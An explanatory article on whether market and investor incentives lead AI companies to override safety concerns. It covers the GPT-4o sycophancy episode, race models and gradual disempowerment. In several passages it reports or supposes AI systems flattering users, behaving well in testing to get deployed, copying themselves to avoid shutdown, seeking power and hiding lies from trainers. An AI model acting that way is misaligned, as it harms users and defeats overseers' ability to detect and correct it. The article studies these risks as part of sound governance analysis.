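# Whether markets and economic incentives would override safety concerns about profitable AI

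## What it would mean for profit to override AI safety

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) earn money from it and raise much more from investors who expect larger earnings later. Many researchers, and some of the companies' own staff, think advanced AI systems could do serious harm, whether by feeding one user's delusions or by helping someone build a biological weapon. A debate in AI governance concerns what companies will do when profit and safety conflict. One side expects them to build, release and keep running systems they have reason to think are dangerous. The other side argues that safety can be profitable because customers, investors, courts and insurers all dislike disasters.

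A company might earn a great deal from an AI system, then hear from its engineers that the system may do serious harm and that a fix would take months. Its managers could pause the system and lose the income in the meantime, or keep running it.

Managers at OpenAI faced a mild form of this choice in April 2025. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, the company tested a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on a small share of users, who preferred it and were more likely to come back daily. The team in charge of the chatbot's tone thought the new version felt off because it flattered people and tried too hard to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25. Users complained at once, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed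 with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had made "the wrong call" in favoring the good trial results over its testers' doubts. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Whether profit overrode safety in that case is less obvious than it looks.

### AI as a worker and AI as an asset

Much of the pressure in this debate comes from capital markets, where savings turn into investment through shares, bonds and similar claims. A saver who buys a share owns part of a company, and one who buys a bond lends it money. Either way, the company gets money to spend now and the saver gets a claim on what it earns later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, stresses that new technologies depend heavily on capital markets because they need large sums up front and involve more risk and longer waits than banks usually accept.

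Financial firms use AI to trade, advise clients and run internal operations, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes consultation report on AI in capital markets* (2025), a law firm's summary of findings by the international body of securities regulators. More than 80% of financial firms have adopted AI to some degree, and 52% are experimenting with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

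Investors also have money in AI, through AI companies' shares and the bonds that pay for data centres. Technology companies make up nearly half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese article on a Bloomberg analysis. Borrowing has also grown fast. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest data-centre operators will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

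The two roles give people different reasons to dismiss a warning. A bank that switches off a trading system loses what the system would have earned, and perhaps some clients. The owners of an AI company can lose much more than the sales of one delayed product, because the company's share price depends on profits that investors expect years from now. A safety finding that casts doubt on a whole line of products also casts doubt on all of those profits.

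### Why a company may spend too little on safety

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, inside the company or with customers. Safety investment is the money, computing power or time that a company spends on reducing the chance or size of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of gathering extra data and training a model on it so that the model avoids toxic answers and refuses to give legal advice it is not fit to give. Waiting also counts as safety investment, and is often the expensive part of it.

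How much a company invests in safety depends on how much of the harm it would pay for. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. In *What Are Externalities?*, Helbling (2010) describes the resulting problem as prices that do not fully capture costs.

Suppose a company can release a system today or spend six months making it safe. Releasing today brings $100 million of extra profit, and customers get another $50 million of value beyond what they pay. It also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a failure that does $30 billion of damage to people who never bought anything, so the expected harm is $300 million. Fines, lawsuits and lost business would cost the company a tenth of the damage.

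| | What the company counts | What everyone together counts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | +$100 million | +$100 million |
| Extra value to customers | not counted | +$50 million |
| Expected harm | −$30 million | −$300 million |
| Result of releasing today | +$70 million | −$150 million |

The externality is the $270 million of expected harm that the company does not pay for. The company can choose to hurry without anyone being wicked or careless. It would wait if it had to pay for more than a third of the $300 million in expected harm, because that would exceed the $100 million it gains by hurrying. Much of the dispute over AI and markets is about how large a share companies pay in practice and what could raise it.

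Fear of its own losses gives a company some reason to be cautious. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of companies that adopt AI agents, the risk of a security breach leads a company to deploy less than it would without that risk. It may still deploy more than is good for society, because a hijacked agent can damage customers, partners and public infrastructure, and the company does not bear all of those losses.

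The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official statement of the problem. Over 100 experts helped to produce it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its discussion of market failures gives several reasons why companies may do too little about safety. Private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many of the harms fall on third parties. A company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. It is also unclear who is liable when a harm involves a model's developer, the builder of an application and a user. The report's example is non-consensual sexual imagery, which causes the victim psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product.

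The wording is cautious ("may not be sufficiently incentivised"), and the argument concerns the direction of the incentives without measuring how far any company falls short. Overriding safety concerns is also a narrower charge than underspending on safety, so a company could underspend without overriding them.

### What counts as an override

People override a safety concern when they take it seriously but act against it for gain, and most of the harm would fall on others. In the example above, the managers override the concern if they believe the 1 in 100 figure, understand what it means for everyone else, and release the system for the sake of the $70 million. Small changes to the example would produce cases that are not overriding but look much the same from outside.

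*A trade-off worth making.* If the chance of failure is 1 in 300, the expected harm drops to $100 million, against $150 million of benefits, so releasing today does more good than harm. Every useful technology involves choices like this, and few people object to selling cars as such. But the people exposed to the harm may get none of the benefits. The trade-off is worth making for everyone only if those people also benefit enough, or are compensated enough, that they would accept it. A release that is good in total but bad for identifiable people who never agreed to it is a borderline case.

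Engineers and managers may honestly disagree about the risk. Suppose the engineers put the chance of harm at 1 in 100, and the managers, having looked at the same tests, put it at 1 in 1,000. On the managers' figure the expected harm is $30 million, and release is plainly right. The managers may be badly wrong about the risk without putting profit ahead of safety. But people who hold shares in the company have a reason to find the lower number convincing, and they may not notice that this is affecting their judgment. One sign of this would be an estimate that changed as the launch date approached, without new evidence.

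*Ignorance* means that nobody thought of the failure at all. This excuses less than it seems to, because a company can stay ignorant by not running a test. OpenAI's launch checks in April 2025 included no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. That looks like neglect. It would be worse if anyone had left out the test to avoid learning the result, but neither account of the episode gives evidence of that.

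### Four questions for a real case

Outsiders cannot observe managers' motives directly, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every case: who knew of the risk, who gained, who bore the harm, and would the actor have chosen differently without rivals or investors?

Accounts differ on who at OpenAI knew that GPT-4o was sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Three employees told the Times reporters that the tone team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the team's concern never reached the formal review. In that case, the decision-makers knew that experts disliked something about the model but may not have known that it was dangerous. The wider risk was known inside the company. Some of the harm from training chatbots to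 keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", according to Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research there.

OpenAI stood to gain, because the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success and the company needed billions of dollars from investors, while users bore the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these crises.

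The question about rivals and investors is the hardest to answer. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Although this is good evidence of pressure in October, it is weak evidence about April. A company with no rivals might also have trusted a trial in which people liked the product.

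So the April launch looks more like a bad decision made with partial knowledge than a clear override. OpenAI came closer to an override when it then went back to the March version. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had been too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. By then it knew about the fault, though not the scale of the harm. But users wanted those gains too, so the choice was partly an ordinary trade-off.

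Documents from lawsuits can show who at a company knew about a safety concern without showing why the company overrode it. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* describes messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained from Meta, the owner of Facebook. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" on the company's chatbots and that leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta accuses the attorney general of cherry-picking. If the messages are representative, people inside Meta knew of the concern and proposed a remedy. But the quoted exchange gives no reason for the refusal, so it can't show that money was behind it.

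### Harm to users, to third parties and to everyone

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by their source, such as malicious use or malfunction. Sorting them by who gets hurt is more useful for a question about incentives, because that largely determines whether the company hears about the harm and pays for it.

Markets have the best chance of limiting everyday harms to users, because users can complain and leave. Loud complaints led to OpenAI's quick retreat in April 2025. Tsoy models this reasoning mathematically. Several companies, say travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, buy access to one developer's model. Each agency's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the amount of safety training data, *b* is the cost at stake from the model's remaining errors, *β* is how quickly more data helps, and *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training. An agency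 with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals and takes business from them, so competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. But the developer may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work.

The result assumes that accidents hurt the agency, through its reputation or penalties. Flattery fits this assumption poorly, because the people it harmed often liked it. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more. Still, a company that judges satisfaction by how often people return would count its worst-off users among its most satisfied.

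Third parties have less leverage over the company. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image may never have used the tool that made it, and she has no subscription to cancel. The same goes for someone whose records leak after a breach at a hospital's supplier. The harm doesn't reduce the company's profits unless a court, a regulator or public anger makes it pay.

Catastrophic harms, such as an engineered epidemic or the loss of human control over a powerful AI system, could reach the company's own managers and shareholders, which gives them a personal reason for care that is missing when the victim is a stranger. But each of them would bear only a tiny part of the total harm, and they can learn almost nothing about the risk from past launches. If every launch carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a company would have a 99% chance of making a hundred launches without one, and managers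 and investors could easily read that record as proof that the warnings were wrong. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a limited comparison with environmental damage, in that the harm may be irreversible. A company that had caused an epidemic could not undo it the way OpenAI could restore an earlier chatbot in about a day. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so its fairly hopeful result about competition does not apply to them.

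## The argument that profitable AI will be used despite known danger

A common reply to worries about dangerous AI is that nobody would use it. If engineers found that a system might wipe out humanity, the reply goes, their company would scrap it, because its managers don't want to die any more than its customers do. Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), thinks this is too quick. So does the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose long report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) asks why anyone would deploy a system that might turn on its makers. Their reasoning fits into four premises and a conclusion:

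1. A dangerous AI system can still be useful and profitable.
2. The people who decide whether to use it get much of the gain and bear little of the expected harm.
3. Refusing seems pointless to each of them if others will go ahead anyway.
4. Stopping gets more expensive as more people come to depend on the system.
5. So knowing about the danger does not reliably prevent use.

The word "reliably" makes the conclusion fairly modest. It would still hold if many people refused but a few did not. If ten developers could each build a catastrophic system, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten would refuse is only about 35%. Real developers watch one another, so either caution or haste might spread among them.

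### A $10 billion launch

In a hypothetical example, a company worth $500 billion can gain $10 billion by launching an AI system now, but there is a 1% chance that the system causes a disaster costing $5 trillion. The company can't lose more than its full value, so its expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and the launch leaves it $5 billion better off on average. The expected loss to society is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, which is five times the $10 billion gain.

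On these numbers, launching is worthwhile for the company if the chance of disaster is below 2%, but worthwhile for society only if it is below 0.2%. Between those two figures, the company has a financial reason to launch and everyone else has a reason to stop it.

The prospect of a worse disaster would not make the company more careful. If the harm doubled to $10 trillion, society's expected loss would double too, but the company's would stay at $5 billion because it would lose everything in either case. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worse for small firms. A start-up worth $5 billion would face an expected loss of only $50 million from the same launch.

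### Would anyone buy it?

The example assumes that a dangerous system can bring in $10 billion, but a system people know is unsafe sounds like a poor product. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously. He argues that if nobody can give house-cleaning robots the right goals, we should expect lots of firms struggling to make a profitable robot rather than lots of robots killing people's cats.

That works for faults that show up in ordinary use. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations, or only after a customer gives the system access to bank accounts, will cost the developer few sales before it appears. The systems that worry Carlsmith do well in tests, are extremely useful, and then behave differently in conditions the testers didn't foresee. A system with long-term goals of its own might even behave well during testing to get released.

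Carlsmith compares such systems to a new species of chimpanzee, bred to be cleverer than humans. Scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food for designing vaccines, clean energy technology and business strategies. Everyone knows the chimps would take power if they got the chance. He thinks people would find it very hard not to use the chimps in a pandemic, and that anyone who held back would fall behind business and military competitors who didn't.

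The analogy is persuasive about usefulness, but it makes the danger unusually obvious. Good test results make a real AI system attractive and also make it easier to believe the system is safe. Many of the launches Carlsmith has in mind would therefore be honest mistakes about the risk rather than decisions to override a concern taken seriously.

### The owners would die too

In the $10 billion example, the company can lose no more than its own existence, but its owners could die, so it may seem odd to claim that they bear little of the harm from a disaster that kills everyone.

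Grace responds with the example of a manager deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet. He believes that models will become a threat to humanity at some size, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that this one is dangerous. He cares a lot about the future of humanity, but less than ten times as much as he cares about his career. A 1% risk to humanity therefore matters less to him than a tenth of his career, and calling off the project would damage his career by more than that, so he deploys the model.

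This manager's values aren't rare, though people may find them repulsive. Carlsmith points out that people have often risked their lives for power, glory or scientific discovery. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes an earlier description of extinction risks as market failures, in which an individual gets no noticeable benefit from paying to reduce the risk.

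The objection gets stronger as the risk becomes larger and more immediate. A manager who believed a launch had a one in three chance of killing her within a year would be unlikely to go ahead for a bonus. Grace's argument relies partly on delay, since she expects the catastrophe in many scenarios to come decades after the decisions that caused it. If AI develops faster than she expects, the people making those decisions have more reason to fear for themselves.

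Staff at AI companies also have more direct reasons to decide against safety. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, and the comments under his announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), include a long argument about whether he should accept shares in the company. He agreed that staff who hold shares can lose money, potentially a lot, by deciding in favour of safety. He planned to accept the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and to keep thinking about the question. Another Anthropic employee wrote that share value had almost no effect on their own judgement. Someone replied, plausibly, that people don't notice everything that influences them.

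### Does refusing achieve anything?

Grace argues that if many people each expect dangerous systems to be used anyway, even those who would refuse if the choice were theirs alone have a reason to use them, because they would lose something by refusing and save nobody.

The best reply is in Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds it first and 60% if its rival does. A country that expects its rival to rush should therefore rush too, because winning lowers the risk and gives it more say over what follows. But if the risk falls to 10% when neither rushes, a country that expects its rival to wait has a selfish reason to wait as well, even without a treaty, because rushing would raise its own risk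 of extinction from 10% to 50%.

So refusing is pointless only for someone who expects the others to go ahead, and that expectation can itself cause a race. But Carlsmith adds that a competitor who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever anyone else does, and that one such competitor may be enough to make mutual restraint fail.

Some evidence suggests that expectations can change. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. This statement of intent carries some weight because it comes from someone inside a leading developer, but making it is much easier than slowing down.

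Carlsmith's choice of employer shows how persuasive this premise is. He thinks no private company should be able to impose a risk of extinction on everyone, and that Anthropic is in danger of doing so. He went to work there anyway, partly because he thought the world would be worse off if only the other developers existed. He may well be right, but anyone at a rival company who thinks their own employer is the careful one can reason the same way.

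Governments could take this decision away from competitors by binding all of them at once. Carlsmith notes in his 2022 report that drug companies also gain from being first but don't compete by making their drugs ever less safe, and he suggests that regulation, liability and market forces may be the reason. In his 2026 essay, he is relatively hopeful about rules within one country, though still pessimistic in absolute terms, and he sees agreements between countries as the hardest part. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people who work on AI safety treat enormous technical problems as a reason for enormous effort, and that slowing AI down isn't clearly harder than making it safe.

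This seems the weakest of the four premises because it describes what people believe when no one has organised, and people sometimes do organise.

### Why not switch it off?

An AI system that turns out to be dangerous while in use could sometimes be switched off easily. In Carlsmith's example, a lab notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be far harder to remove, and getting rid of every copy might mean shutting down the internet.

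The fourth premise concerns a more ordinary difficulty, the loss of people who can do the work without AI. A month after a hospital adopts an AI system, it still employs the people who did the work before. Five years later they may have left, with nobody trained to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can begin before the system is ready. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, which makes them need the AI more.

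The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) raises the concern that competition and the need to repay debt will drive the leading AI companies to rush. A company that has borrowed against future sales can't easily give up those sales. Some countries require trading algorithms to have an off-switch, but an off-switch is of little use if no one can afford to use it.

Small early accidents might change people's minds about using dangerous AI. Carlsmith calls them "warning shots" and expects some, because weaker systems are worse at hiding what they do and easier to correct. After a bad enough accident, governments might pass laws and companies might recall products. He gives examples of societies holding back from a technology. Countries such as the US cut back nuclear power after well-known accidents (perhaps by too much, he thinks), and people have avoided human cloning mainly on ethical grounds.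 Nuclear weapons have also spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough. Developers may correct the behaviour they see without fixing its cause. For instance, a system penalised for lying might learn to avoid only the lies its trainers would catch. More capable systems would also be better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer while the problem remained. Some developers might also carry on despite knowing the danger. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions are still a problem. Carlsmith admits that the comparison is loose, since harm from AI could be quicker and easier to trace.

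Nuclear power may be the best evidence against the fourth premise. Countries closed reactors even though people depend on electricity about as much as on anything, but they had other power stations to fall back on. A society's ability to switch off a dangerous AI system probably depends on having kept another way to do the work, which costs money even in years when it isn't needed.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

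Carlsmith assigned a probability to each statement in a longer version of the argument. It concerns AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would let them do. Each probability assumes that the statements above it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
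| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |
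| All six | about 5% |

He warned readers not to rely on the result. When he tried low and high values for each statement, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, and in 2025 he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future. The 2025 figure has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Rohin Shah, reviewing the report in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% with his own numbers and then thought 4% was more accurate, mainly because he was more optimistic about remedies.

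None of these figures estimates how often profit would override safety. The 40% in the third row reflects both how hard these systems are to make safe and the incentives involved, and it includes cases in which decision-makers don't know that the system is unsafe. Carlsmith also leaves a 35% chance that the trillion-dollar damage never happens, partly because people would have learned from earlier accidents and partly because everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake.

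### When nobody makes a reckless decision

Grace's page also gives an example of a much smaller decision. Someone needs a lawyer, and a human charges $10,000 while an AI system costs $100. The client believes that the AI system has bad motives and that hiring such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and she cares about that. But her one case makes hardly any difference, so she hires the AI system and saves $9,900. Humans could lose control of an economy through millions of choices like hers.

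*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes a hypothetical company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that designs batteries, its workers with robots, and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each change makes it more profitable. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Alexander writes that if every company did the same, the economy would be "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

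This could happen without anyone planning it. A firm might begin by letting AI choose its suppliers, because the AI is quicker and finds better prices. The AI would tend to pick suppliers that can quote and deliver at the same speed, which are likely to be automated too. Investors, or the software that invests for them, would move money into automated firms because those firms were growing faster. The software would then reinvest the profits in more firms of the same kind. People would still own the shares, but they would no longer choose how the money was used.

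Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), a set of stories about how AI could lead to human extinction, calls this kind of network a "production web". Its companies need little more than a site, some 3D printers and electricity to start, and they supply one another until they need nothing from companies outside. No single person or machine causes the disaster in these stories. Critch blames processes that are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", and gives wars and economies as familiar examples. A manager who refused to automate would lose orders to a firm that had automated.

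Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of why this might be bad for people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of output goes to paying for labour. Companies make what people want largely because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work and nobody shared out the proceeds, people would make up a shrinking part of the market and firms would have less reason to serve them. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, automated firms outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities.

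Alexander raised the first objection to his own idea. The earliest companies have to sell to people, or to other companies that do, and someone has to finance the first fund. Humans should therefore remain "the stockholders of last resort", however many firms lie in between. A closed loop, in which a steel company and a mining-robot company sold only to each other forever, could arise only by accident, because no one would want to pay for it. He was less confident about long chains. If each of a hundred firms between a mine and the final customer met 99% of what the next one needed (an invented figure), only 37% of the customer's original purpose would survive.

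A sharper objection is that an automated firm can be efficient and still serve its owners. If its AI does what the shareholders want, it can join the production web, trade on equal terms and pay them the profits. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain why humans would lose out. Either the AI's goals or the owners' ability to check what it is doing must also fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect checking to fail because the work will be too fast, too large and too complicated for people to follow. That prediction about oversight is plausible, but good AI auditors might prove it wrong. The objection also doesn't address people who own no shares, who could lose their wages even if every firm served its owners perfectly.

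Governments could tax the automated firms and give everyone a share. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would only move the problem, since a state that lived on AI profits would no longer need its citizens' work or taxes and might stop listening to them. They cite states that live on oil revenue as a precedent. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil revenue, but it was already a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens.

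The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with Alexander about what would be lost. Alexander's post grew out of his review of Hanson's book about an economy run by emulated human minds. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that Alexander sees value in such minds only when they aren't working. An economy full of busy, conscious workers might be worth having even if none of them were human. But this defence holds only if the workers are conscious, and it offers little comfort to the humans they replace.

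All these scenarios also need AI to keep improving, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption those accounts share. If AI stayed bad at some necessary jobs, the people doing them would keep their wages and some bargaining power. A slow process would also give people time to notice it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. If those figures stayed low while companies automated everything else, that would be good evidence that people could hand over the work without handing over control.

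## How competition between developers affects safety

Two companies can both want a slow, careful race and still end up in a fast and dangerous one. Suppose they are about to release rival AI systems into a market worth $100 billion. If both wait until their systems are safe, they split the market evenly. If only one hurries, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. But each company that hurries adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the whole market. On average, in billions of dollars, they can expect to earn:

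| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| **A hurries** | A 64, B 16 | A 30, B 30 |

Company A does better by hurrying, whatever B does. It gets 64 instead of 50 if B waits, and 30 instead of 16 if B hurries. B is in the same position, so both hurry and get 30 each, though they would get 50 each if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a simple race to the bottom, in which competitors lower safety in response to one another until they reach a level they would all reject if they could decide together.

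The outcome depends on the first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from releasing a product before rivals do. If only one company hurried and it got $60 billion of the market, it could expect $48 billion, less than the $50 billion it would get by waiting. In this example, hurrying alone is more profitable than waiting only if it brings more than $62.5 billion of the market.

Competitive pressure is how much a company's chance of winning rises when it puts slightly more effort into competing. It is highest when rivals are close to even. A company that is two years ahead, or hopelessly behind, gains little from a few extra weeks of work and can spend them on testing instead. So two evenly matched companies may be under more pressure to cut back on safety than ten companies with one clear leader.

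### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

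A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start out completely safe. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 to this team, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.01. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is twice the loss, so both teams make the cut.

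The cuts stop eventually because a less safe victory is worth less. At a safety level of 0.5, another cut of 0.01 would gain 0.005 and cost 0.005, so neither team has a reason to change. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The general formula, for teams that know nothing about capabilities, is

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

where *n* is the number of teams, and teams choose complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each of the five wins only a fifth of the time, so it pays for its own recklessness less often, but a cut in safety improves its chances by just as much as before.

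Halving the enmity makes both teams in the two-team race completely safe, because losing seems less bad. A larger *µ* also improves safety, since differences in skill then decide most races and skimping on safety rarely changes the winner.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

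| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. In the two-team race with an enmity of 1, each team that knows its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. Even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the level every team chose when none knew its own capability, and all other teams choose less.

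When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and sets its safety at 0.5. The second team can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just below 0.3, and with an enmity of 1, it would rather have a 30% chance of success than lose. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the chance of disaster. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

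The model is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, but its percentages can't serve as forecasts because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies. It also leaves out a lot by assuming that each team chooses its level of safety only once, that there are no customers to please along the way, and that the race ends with the first powerful AI.

### Is a third competitor worse than a second?

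New AI companies compete with existing ones for chips and engineers, whereas each new team in Armstrong's model brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) therefore assumes that the whole industry shares a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between safety and speed in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the paper's model, when more firms share the same pool, the industry devotes more of it to speed and less to safety, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

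They also find that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to benefit only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway.

A made-up example shows how that could be rational. Suppose the winner gets $100 billion if all goes well, but there is a 60% chance of a disaster that costs every firm $100 billion, whether or not it took part. A firm that wins then loses $20 billion on average. If a rival wins, the firm gets no prize but still faces the disaster, so it loses $60 billion on average. The firm would prefer that nobody raced, but if others are racing, it loses less by joining in. In UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda gives the same explanation: "Because other firms are racing."

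*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning to conclude that players may race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. If a firm would suffer equally from the catastrophe whether or not it races, making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change its decision. This holds only if the firm's own entry adds nothing to the danger, which may be nearly true when it has twenty rivals, but a firm with only one rival could end the race by dropping out.

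By the same logic, executives who warn about AI, ask for regulation and spend billions on building it could be sincere about all three. A firm that would lose by slowing down alone may still gain from a rule that slows every firm.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when the number of firms is below the critical number, it also makes AGI safer because the firms can spend more on safety. Limits on computing power, a popular proposal, could therefore do harm in an industry with only a few firms and good in a crowded one.

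Adding competitors does not reduce safety in every model. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that adding more makes them less reckless. He is also one of the three economists who developed the fixed-pool model, so the results differ because of the models' assumptions, not because they come from different schools of thought. Going from one developer to two is risky in both models. Whether a third increases the risk seems to depend on what it brings and whom it takes resources from.

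### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Developers racing to build AI can also end up racing to release it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) use a two-period model to study when firms release their systems. A firm can release its system in the first period and learn from use whether it is safe, or test it first and release it in the second. Tests may miss a flaw, but they never flag a safe system as unsafe. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and the harm stops.

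They begin with a single firm that has no rivals and ask how much of the harm it should pay for. Its decision matches the public interest when

(harm to others that the firm doesn't pay for) / (the firm's liability) = (consumer surplus) / (profit).

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and consumer surplus is the value customers get beyond what they pay. If a safe system would bring 10 in profit and 30 in consumer surplus, the firm gets a quarter of the benefits, so it should pay for a quarter of any harm. Releasing the system is then worthwhile for the firm exactly when it is worthwhile for society. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would hold back some systems that were worth releasing.

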